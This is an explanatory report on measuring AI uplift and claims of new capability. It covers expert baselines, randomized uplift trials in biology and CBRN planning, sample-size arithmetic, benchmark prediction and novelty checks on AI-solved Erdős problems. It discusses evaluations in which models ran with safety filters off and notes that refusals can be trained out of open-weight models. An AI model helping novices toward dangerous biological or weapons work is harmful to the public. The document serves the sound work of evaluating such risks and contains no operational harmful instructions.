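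METR replies in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a two-hour task is one that takes two hours for someone with little or no context, such as a new hire or a freelancer. METR also tries to make its tasks self-contained, so that prior knowledge helps less than it would in an ordinary job. The results on METR's own software support this reading, because the models performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted and worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

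This seems a good answer for METR's purpose of following a trend with a consistent measure. It doesn't justify a developer's use of a time horizon as evidence that a model can replace experienced staff. The measure also increasingly lacks tasks that are long enough, and METR has warned since May 2026 that results above 16 hours are unreliable.

### When beating experts is not new

A small group of experts can easily miss an ability that exists in the wider profession. If one specialist in 20 can do a task, there is an 86% chance that none of three randomly chosen recruits can, and a 29% chance that none of 24 can. Ruling out a rate of one in 20 with 95% confidence would take 59 recruits, all of whom fail. A tester with less money should ask people in the profession who is known to be good at the task and recruit those specialists, instead of recruiting more at random.

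Experts working outside their specialty are a weak comparison, however many take part. Adding another hundred generalists to Microsoft's study would measure generalists' performance more precisely, but it would not show how haematologists perform. Similarly, asking more security researchers who have spent their careers on websites to attack a browser would not show how browser specialists perform.

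If the experts were tested without their normal tools, the developer can still claim that the model beats unaided experts. To claim a new capability, the developer would have to repeat the comparison with experts who have those tools, including the best public model. Even a clear win would show only that the model outperformed the people who took part. Finding out whether anyone had ever reached the same result requires a search of earlier work.

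## Trials with a control group that has no AI

Uplift trials randomly assign some people to work with AI and others to work without it. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025. It used low-risk materials to test whether language models would help novices with the laboratory work involved in making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial in detail, from recruitment to analysis.

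### How the trial worked

Researchers first have to decide whose performance matters. Active Site recruited 153 adults from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. These participants stood in for people with harmful intentions, whom researchers can't recruit. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, they warn that such substitutes differ from real attackers in their motives and constraints.

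All participants received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI and 76 to work without it. The random numbers came from a public source so that outsiders could check the assignment.

The control group's tools define the baseline. Active Site's internet group could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks. Firewalls blocked chatbots and AI search summaries. Participants couldn't send messages or post on forums, so they couldn't ask an expert. The AI group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals to reach but no instructions.

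Active Site pre-registered the trial by filing its plan with an outside registry before the participants started. The plan named a primary outcome, the result on which the main conclusion would rest. This was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, since failing any one would stop someone from making a virus. Without a primary outcome, researchers could measure many things and report whichever looked best. If they tested 20 unrelated measures of a useless tool, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level.

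The researchers later made some changes, such as cutting the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original level because participants had received too little material to reach it. They made this cut before they knew which results belonged to which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

Participants always know whether they are using AI, but graders don't need to know. In Active Site's trial, participants labelled their samples with codes, and two coordinators who did no grading collected the samples and mixed the two groups' together. This kept the graders from knowing which group each sample came from, but participants' expectations could still affect their effort. During the trial, people in the AI group came to think that AI was helping them less, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

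If people in the control group secretly use AI, the trial understates how much AI helps. Suppose novices succeed 20% of the time without a model and 60% with it. If a quarter of the control group uses the model anyway, that group's success rate rises to 30% and the measured gain falls from 40 points to 30. In Active Site's trial, only four people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

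Another 25 people dropped out or missed too many sessions. The main analysis kept them in their original groups and counted them as not completing the tasks. This protects the comparison, because people who give up may differ from people who stay, and the model may affect who gives up. On the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded when everyone was counted, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But among people who attended regularly, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant.

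### No significant difference

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| Using a pipette accurately | 82% | 78% |

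In the first row, only four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting novices' chances of success to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18.

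The trial was too small for success rates this low. Active Site had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and at those rates about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the gain. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had nearly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the increase.

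A trial that finds no significant difference may still have missed a real effect. To show that an effect is small, researchers need to set an equivalence margin before the trial, which is the largest effect they would treat as negligible. They then check whether the confidence interval stays within that margin. If only an increase would be dangerous, only the upper end of the interval has to be below the margin.

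Active Site designed its trial to detect a gain, but its results can illustrate how a margin works. The interval for the difference in completion rate runs from roughly 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better.

| Margin, if set in advance | Upper end of the interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percentage points | About 7 points | Any gain is below the margin |
| 5 percentage points | About 7 points | Unresolved |
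| Twice the success rate | 2.62 times | Unresolved |

The trial is good evidence against a gain of fifteen points, which the specialists and forecasters had predicted. It does not settle whether AI doubled a small chance of success, which could matter if many people tried. With success rates near 6%, ruling out a gain of more than three points would take a much larger trial, with about a thousand people per group.

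Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which uses far more successes than the primary outcome. They estimate that AI makes novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 86%. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish. These results make a modest benefit more likely than none, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

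### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One popular explanation for the weak result was that laboratory work depends on practical skill that no chatbot can teach. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. If this were the only reason, better models would make little difference to the result.

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND re-examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and their findings weaken that explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right materials on a computer before doing anything by hand. According to the original data, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested a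 success rate of 21% for the hands-on part.

However, many of the 56 requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. By the researchers' recount, only 29 chose materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of these (41%) succeeded. Many of the failures therefore happened before the hands-on work began, at a step where a language model ought to be useful.

The 41% success rate may overstate how well the others would have done, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. As a rough upper estimate, if all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12.

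Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 handled poorly written questions better and no longer made several of the mistakes that had held participants back. This makes the 2025 result a weak guide to newer models. It would take a new trial to measure how much the newer models would help, because a participant might ignore good advice or fail at the next step.

### What written tasks leave out

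Most earlier uplift trials asked people to write plans or answer questions. In a 2024 trial, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts' ratings of how workable the plans were did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. The biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In 2025, Anthropic reported that novices who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high as a control group without it.

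A larger study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a bigger effect. Novices solved eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets that experts had attempted.

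The choice of models can't explain why this result differs from Active Site's, because both studies used models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The designs differed somewhat. Ten of Zhang and colleagues' participants answered most of the written questions, and they alternated between working with and without AI instead of being assigned at random. A few participants also found some of the questions online. But these flaws seem too small to account for a fourfold gain.

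The tasks are a better explanation. A model can answer a written question by itself, so a novice could score well just by copying the answer. In this study, models working alone often did better than novices who used them. In a laboratory, someone has to follow the advice and notice when it is wrong. Even Active Site's trial left out much of the real work, since it provided the equipment and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one project.

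Suppose a job has a written step and a hands-on step. A model raises novices' success rate on the written step from 20% to 80%, but their success rate on the hands-on step is 10% with or without it. A written test would show a gain of 60 percentage points, while success at the whole job would rise from 2% to 8%. That is a fourfold increase, but most novices would still fail.

Written trials are still useful when the real task is too dangerous to test. Amazon asked 527 people without specialist expertise to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report that the company defined "material" uplift in advance. The improvement had to be statistically significant and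 at least 10% of the grading scale, both for people who used AI from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological plans met this definition. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model fell below the threshold when retested.

Defining a material effect beforehand makes the result much easier to interpret. But Amazon's rule counts a gain only if it is statistically significant, so a small study would tend to find no material uplift. With an equivalence test, the company would instead have to show that any gain was below the threshold. The revision test also gave people a second day of work that the control group did not get, so some of their improvement may have come from the extra time.

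### Fewer people will work without AI

Control groups without AI are becoming harder to maintain in trials of ordinary work, because people expect to use AI. METR ran into this problem when it repeated a trial with software developers. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced developers submitted tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Fortune reports that the 16 developers had expected AI to speed them up. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

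METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, the ten developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider these figures unreliable because so many developers did not want to work without AI.

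Some developers declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

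If developers withhold tasks from a trial, the results can miss most of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of six tasks and eight hours on each of the other four, so it cuts the total time by 38%. If she submits only the first six, the measured saving will be 10%. METR therefore thinks its second set of estimates is probably too low.

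METR's possible remedies include running shorter trials with higher pay and giving everyone the same fixed task so that nobody can hold tasks back. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. This would reduce selection among tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part.

People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described similar difficulties in other fields. One expected cheating by control participants who use AI to be a bigger problem than cheating in drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug elsewhere. Researchers can hand out restricted laptops, monitor their use, or let participants admit afterwards, without penalty, that they used AI. The AI group's tools can also change. One interviewee had seen a public model refuse more requests after an update, which would leave researchers comparing people who had used different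 versions.

Even if a ban on AI is perfectly enforced, people who have relied on AI for years may be out of practice at working without it and may perform worse than similar people did before AI existed. In that case, the trial would overstate what AI has added since then. It would still give a fair estimate of what those people would lose if they had to work without AI today.

### What a trial against no AI shows about a new model

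Safeguard decisions that depend on the total gain from AI still need this kind of trial, but a claim about one new model is harder to support with one. Active Site's AI group could switch between three companies' models and gained access to two more during the trial, so the result can't be attributed to any one model.

The pace of releases is another obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which companies launched four leading models, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026). The co-author suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether faster tests still predict what people can do. Companies would use the faster tests for the releases in between and tighten safeguards later if a trial showed they needed to. Tightening safeguards later wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because the company can't withdraw it.

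Comparing separate trials won't isolate a new model's contribution. Suppose one trial finds that an older model adds 30 percentage points over no AI, and a trial a year later finds that a new model adds 40. The extra ten points could come from the new model, different recruits, people's growing skill with AI, or chance. If each estimate has a margin of error of ten points, the difference between them has a margin of about 14.

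A trial whose control group has no AI can refute a claim of new capability more easily than it can support one. If people with the new model do at most seven points better than people with only the internet, they would also do at most seven points better than people with a public model, unless the public model makes people do worse than they would with the internet alone. METR's first trial shows that AI sometimes does make people do worse. But a large gain over no AI may be mostly a gain that a public model would also provide. Measuring what the new model adds requires a control group with a public model, as in the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which randomly assigned people to one of two models.

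## Trials that compare a new model with a public one

Since a public model might provide most of a new model's gain over no AI, a trial should compare the new model with both.

### The three-arm design

A three-arm trial randomly assigns people to work without AI, with the best public model or with the new model. All three groups, or arms, get the same task, time and ordinary tools. In the software example, they would succeed 20%, 50% and 60% of the time, respectively. The new model's marginal capability is its 10-point lead over the public model. Its 40-point lead over no AI matters more for safeguards. Because both figures come from one trial, a change in the recruits or the date can't explain the gap between them.

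Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, AI alone and people with AI, but these three conditions don't show what a new model adds beyond an old one.

People in the new-model arm should normally keep the public model too, because marginal capability is what the new model adds to baseline resources. Suppose novices who can use both models succeed 65% of the time, because they can use each model to catch some of the other's mistakes. The new model then adds 15 points. The 10-point figure is right for someone who will pay for only one model.

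When a trial compares two models instead of comparing AI with no AI, researchers can hide which model each participant has. Participants then can't try harder because they know they have the new one. They may still recognise a model by its style, so researchers should ask them afterwards which one they think they used.

The arm without AI is still hard to fill, but it can be small because the difference between results with and without AI is usually large. Researchers could also ask people beforehand whether they would accept working without AI, then randomly assign those who would to any of the three arms and everyone else to one of the two models. The estimate for no AI would then apply only to the willing group, but the comparison between models would cover everyone.

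### METR's fixed-task pilot

In November 2026, METR published a pilot of the two-model comparison. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them all to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model.) Each participant had eight hours of active human time. The Fable 5 group took roughly 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

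This design avoids the main problems of METR's second developer trial, because participants don't have to work without AI and can't hold back the tasks on which AI would help most. Becker and colleagues also found their time records unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once. That is less of a problem when each participant has a single task and the trial measures active human work time.

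The speed-up doesn't show how much better the final scripts were. Suppose the original script takes 60 minutes to run. People with Opus 4.6 cut that to 30 minutes after eight hours of work, and people with Fable 5 do so after 4.4 hours. The Fable 5 group might then run out of ideas and finish with a script that takes 29 minutes, or keep improving it and finish with one that takes 15. The speed-up is 1.8 in both cases, so a trial of this kind should also report the final results.

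Measuring only the time people spend working also leaves out how long the model runs by itself and what it costs. This is reasonable if researchers' time is the scarce resource. A team short of computing power would want to compare the models at equal spending.

For a claim of new capability, the biggest limitation is the choice of Opus 4.6 as the comparison model. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 came out, so the 1.8-fold figure for switching from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 covers more than one release. Measuring what Fable 5 added on its release day would have required an arm with the best public model available then.

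A single optimisation task is also a narrow sample of research. Running a faster script is enough to score it, but much of research gives slower and less certain feedback. METR distinguishes between uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work, and warns that the three can differ substantially when people change what they do. Suppose a researcher splits her week equally between optimising scripts, where a new model makes her 1.8 times as fast, and writing, where it makes her 1.1 times as fast. She would finish her old week's work about 1.4 times as fast. If she then optimises many more scripts, her average speed-up on her new mix of work will be closer to 1.8, but the extra scripts may be worth very little.

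Results from one trial may not carry over to another. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalysed METR's first developer trial, assuming that AI's effect varies between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, a repeat could plausibly find anything from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to tasks taking 193% more. Recruiting more people for the same task would not reduce this variation, but adding different tasks would help. METR's fixed-task method is promising, but 1.8 is a first estimate for one task. METR presents the work as a pilot, in a series of notes that get less review than its main research.

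### The Beam trial

The AI developer Reflection compared Beam, its first open-weight model, with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, to help decide whether to release Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 people who had no background in science or technology and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. The comparison was sensible because Reflection wanted to know whether Beam would add to the danger from models that people could already download.

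Participants had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, with only their assigned model to help them. Aliases hid the models' names. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, worked with specialists on a marking scheme that had 14 weighted pass-or-fail items. These made up 80% of the score, and the other 20% depended on how far the plan progressed through the necessary stages. An expert graded the plans. Reflection does not say whether it assigned people at random or whether the expert knew which model each person had used.

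| Result | Kimi K3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 6.6 | 0.4 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| People who scored zero | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Mean without the highest Kimi K3 score | 1.1 | 0.4 |

One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85% of the group's combined total. Reflection reported a slight safety advantage for Beam, but wrote that, given the small sample and the outlier, it could only conclude that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

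That conclusion doesn't follow, because ten people per group are too few to establish that almost everyone fails with AI. If almost everyone did fail, the uplift would have to be small, even if the trial had no arm without AI, because a model can't raise the success rate by more than the rate people reach when using it. None of the Beam users scored anywhere near 56, but with ten people the true share who would could be as high as 31%. For Kimi K3, where one person in ten did, it could be as high as 45%.

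It is also strange to be reassured by the outlier, because an unusually good plan is the result that testers most need to investigate when they study whether a model helps novices do something dangerous. The participant may have been lucky, known more than the recruiters realised, or been good at getting answers out of Kimi K3. A conversation log would help testers tell which. The score doesn't prove that the plan would have worked, since nobody tried it in a laboratory.

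The comparison between the two models is equally uncertain. Two of the ten Kimi K3 users scored above zero, as did one of the ten Beam users. The share was therefore ten percentage points lower with Beam, with a 95% confidence interval from 42 points lower to 24 points higher. The trial found no sign that Beam helps novices more than Kimi K3 does, but it could have detected only a very large difference. Given Kimi K3's result, an advantage for Beam would have been statistically significant at the 5% level only if at least eight of the ten Beam users had scored above zero.

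Refusals may explain some of Beam's low scores. On a test of high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 64.6% and Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61% and Kimi K3 scored 60%. People can train refusals out of an open-weight model, so a trial meant to inform its release should include a version without refusals.

Reflection acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant and treated it as one piece of evidence alongside benchmarks and outside tests. That is fair, but the result is very weak evidence.

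### How many people a trial needs

For a pass-or-fail task, researchers can estimate the size of each arm from the two success rates they expect, p₁ and p₂:

**People per arm ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. For a rise from 5% to 15%, the bracketed sum is 0.0475 + 0.1275 = 0.175 and the squared difference is 0.01, so each arm needs about 140 people. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least a 95% chance of detection in safety trials, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. That raises the factor to about 13.

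| Success rates in the two arms | People per arm, 80% chance of detection | People per arm, 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 20 | 32 |
| 5% and 15% | 140 | 230 |
| 50% and 60% | 380 | 640 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 1,130 |

The rows with 20% and 50% show the software example. About 20 people per arm are enough to detect the new model's lead over no AI, but detecting its lead over the public model takes about 380 per arm. A three-arm trial could therefore put 380 people in each AI arm and 40 in the arm without AI. The margin of error for the 40-point total gain would still be only about 13 points.

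A company that wants to show its model adds little needs a large trial too. If novices succeed 10% of the time with either model, the trial needs about 570 people per arm to rule out a gain of five percentage points.

Trials that measure scores or completion times need fewer people than trials that record only pass or fail, because each result contains more information. If the new model raises the average score by half a standard deviation, about 63 people per arm are enough to detect the difference. This is one reason to use a task like METR's, where a script can be slightly or greatly improved. However, partial scores have to reflect partial success that matters, and half of a dangerous plan may be useless.

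*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes having software engineers use each new model on about 50 tasks that take an hour on average with AI, at a cost of roughly $10,000 per model. Researchers would compare the engineers' times with estimates of how long the tasks take without AI. To measure what the new model adds beyond the best public one, they would also need to assign some engineers to the public model at the same time, which would double the cost. If completion times for a given task typically vary by a factor of two, researchers could reliably detect a 1.5-fold speed-up with 50 attempts per model, but they would need about 230 to detect a 1.2-fold speed-up.

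### Trials and release schedules

Companies now release models faster than most researchers can run trials. METR (2026) published its summary of pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) three weeks later. Both were based on ten business days of access. METR (2026) published its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1.

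Suppose a trial task takes one working day. To finish a trial with two arms of 140 people in ten business days, 28 people would have to work each day. A company with a standing panel of volunteers could manage that. Two arms of 680 would need 136 people a day to finish in the same time. This would be even harder with experts, partly because of the expense. An average expert run cost $9,123 in *TasteVal*, and at that rate 1,360 runs would cost more than $12 million.

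If a trial takes three months, a better public model may come out before it ends. The result would still be valid for the models tested and the date of the trial, but the company could no longer use it to claim a lead over the best public model.

Companies could reserve trials for larger improvements. If four releases each add five points to a 10% success rate, comparing the fourth with the original model takes only about 60 people per arm. But that trial would not measure what the fourth release added to the third. To measure that, the company would have to rely on tests without human users, and limit its claim to what the model can do in those conditions.

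Surveys are quicker than trials but a poor substitute for them. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about AI tools. The workers' median estimates of how much the tools changed the value of their work ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold, but METR gave reasons to doubt the size of that effect.

### Predicting uplift from benchmarks

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to keep up with frequent model releases. Researchers would use past trials to estimate how uplift changes with models' scores on public benchmarks, then predict the uplift of a new minor version from its scores. They would run human trials only as spot checks and on models whose predicted uplift passes a threshold.

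The simplest version uses one benchmark. Suppose three older models score 40, 50 and 60 on it and multiply novices' success by 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0. This ratio rises by 0.3 for every ten points, so the predicted ratio for a new model that scores 65 is 2.15. The full proposal combines several benchmarks, each with its own weight, and uses different sets for biology and computer security.

There are far too few trials to estimate those weights. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of public trials on harmful tasks contains only nine uplift ratios, from 0.94 to 2.5. A formula with eight benchmarks and a constant could fit nine numbers perfectly even if the benchmarks had nothing to do with uplift. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also had different ratios in two trials of the same kind of planning task, 2.1 and 1.5. A model's benchmark scores don't change between trials, so no formula based on them alone could have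 predicted both results.

Benchmarks also don't measure what people do with a model's answers. Beam and Kimi K3 both scored about twice the 31% expert reference on the pathogen test, yet 17 of the 20 novices who used them scored zero. SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, uses automated tests to check AI agents' fixes for faults in real programs. A study listed in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed.

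This method is particularly hard to apply to claims of new capability, because they depend on a small difference between two strong models. On the pathogen test, the top five models scored within one percentage point of each other, so the scores could not show which would help a novice most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

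To validate the shortcut, researchers would fit the formula to older models and publish its prediction for a new one before running the trial. They should test it on later models because a formula that is accurate within the range of older models may fail on one that is better than all of them. The formula should also predict more accurately than a simple guess, such as assuming that the new model gives the same uplift as the last one.

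The trials used for validation have to be large. With 140 people per arm and success rates near 10%, the measured difference has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. That is too wide to show whether a predicted difference of five points was more accurate than one of ten.

How accurate the formula must be depends on its use. If its predictions are typically off by 10 points, it could still identify a model that adds 40 points over no AI, but it could not confirm a 10-point lead over a public model unless its errors for the two models were nearly identical. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25 for a related problem, predicting uplift on a dangerous task from uplift on a safe one. A correlation that low would leave about 94% of the variation unexplained, far too much for a release decision.

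Researchers should choose some of the spot checks at random. If they run trials only when the formula predicts high uplift, they will miss the models whose uplift it wrongly predicts to be low. Random checks can miss them too. If the formula badly underestimates three of twelve releases and researchers run trials on three chosen at random, they have a 38% chance of missing all three underestimated models.

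## Checking whether a result was already known

Some claims of new capability rest on a single discovery, such as a proof, a broken cipher or a scientific hypothesis. The baseline for such a claim is everything people had already found, including results most people had forgotten.

### Four checks, in order

The easiest check is to search the literature. The search has to cover other fields' names for the same idea and general theorems that include the result as a special case. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) examined AI answers to questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered one of the questions, apparently without its authors noticing. Another question was a variant of a problem from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Searching for Erdős's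 name would probably have missed both.

The next step is to ask specialists, who remember results that searches miss. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine apparently new solutions. The count fell to four as they searched further, consulted outside experts and published their findings. Every reduction came from the discovery of earlier literature, not errors in the proofs.

The third check is to search for the answer in what the model had seen, including its training data, the files in its prompt and the pages it retrieved. Outsiders can rarely inspect training data, but logs show the rest. When Feng and colleagues learned that four of the AI's solutions already existed, they read its logs and found no sign of direct copying. They couldn't rule out that the AI had absorbed the solutions in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

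The last check is whether anyone had seriously tried to answer the question before the AI did. Feng and colleagues think the right expert could easily have answered nearly all the questions the AI answered. They also find it plausible that people had solved the rest years ago but thought the answers too minor to publish.

Software that verifies proofs can't determine whether a result was already known. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a checked proof establishes a result under stated assumptions, but showing that the result is new requires separate evidence.

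### The ten Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, runs a website that lists more than a thousand of Erdős's problems and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a manager at OpenAI, announced that ten Erdős problems nobody had solved before now had answers, which GPT-5 had "found", and that the model had partly solved another 11. The Decoder reports that Bloom objected at once that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers he had missed. The OpenAI researchers involved deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

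The word "found" caused much of the trouble. In *Erdosgate*, Marcus quotes OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, who later explained that he had been excited about AI helping researchers navigate existing knowledge. Days before the controversy, Bubeck had written that GPT-5 solved one problem by realising that it had been solved 20 years earlier. A non-specialist could have caught the error, because the solutions were citations to existing work.

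*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI's corrected account, lists published solutions to ten problems and partial progress in the literature on ten more. Finding these was useful because mathematicians had been wasting effort on problems that others had already solved. OpenAI could have claimed an advance in literature search, for which the baseline is a mathematician with a search engine and the best earlier public model. A problem's listing as "open" is weak evidence about that baseline, because it roughly means that at least one professional had searched the internet and found nothing, and it doesn't show how long they looked.

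The same mistake soon happened again. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student, posted an AI proof for Problem 333 that he believed was the first of its kind. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, then used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof. But Feng and colleagues, including Barreto, say the argument closely follows earlier human work.

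Their own project shows how much a count of discoveries can shrink. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini, on every problem that Bloom's site then listed as open.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people judged technically correct | 63 |
| Answers to the question Erdős had intended | 13 |
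| Answers with no known earlier solution | 4 |

The count fell from 63 to 13 when the researchers excluded valid answers that did not address the intended problem, usually because its wording was faulty or ambiguous. Of the nine answers that were not new, Aletheia had found five in the literature. It worked out the other four itself, and people later found them in the literature. The researchers spent the most time on these last two stages, and they call their count of new results an upper bound.

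### The unit distance problem

OpenAI handled its next big claim very differently. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, with an exponent approaching 1. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this by constructing sets of points for which the exponent stays a fixed amount above 1. A mathematician later refined the result, putting the exponent at 1.014.

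OpenAI published the proof alongside *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in which nine outside mathematicians verified, simplified and discussed the argument. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI had solicited these remarks. The company therefore chose its own reviewers, but they included Bloom, who had criticized the company in October, and they stated their reservations openly.

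The mathematicians found no earlier disproof, but they did find that the argument relied on ideas already in the number theory literature, some of which the AI's paper didn't properly cite. One of them, Melanie Matchett Wood, pointed out that readers would assume a human who omitted such citations had never seen the work. That assumption doesn't hold for a model trained on a large part of the literature.

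Among the reviewers, Noga Alon believed that every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem, but Bloom thought most of them had probably tried to prove the conjecture, because Erdős believed it. Tim Gowers had never considered disproving it. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of numbers called number fields, but he kept their degree, a measure of their complexity, within a fixed limit. The AI's construction let the degree grow. People had therefore looked less hard for this kind of counterexample than eighty years of failed attempts would suggest.

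Wood believed that the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one, and they had spent as long on it as they spent studying the AI's proof. This claim about the counterfactual baseline is hard to assess because she made it after seeing the answer, and Tsimerman warned that finished proofs always look more obvious than they were. Knowing to look for a counterexample would also have given the experts a valuable hint. Wood added that nobody had any particular reason to assemble such a group.

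The disproof is a new result whether or not she is right. If she is, experts already had the ability to find it, and the model supplied attention that the problem would not otherwise have received.

### Questions with unpublished answers

A tester can avoid much of this work by choosing questions whose answers nobody has published. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions from their own research, each of which they had already solved with a proof of roughly five pages or less. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February. Until then, AI systems could search the web freely, because the answers had never appeared there in readable form.

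They also tried to keep the answers from leaking. Before the release, they tested about 20 questions on AI systems and excluded any for which a system found an existing answer. They turned off the setting that let companies train on their chats, although Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30. For the second round, problem authors used a service that kept no data.

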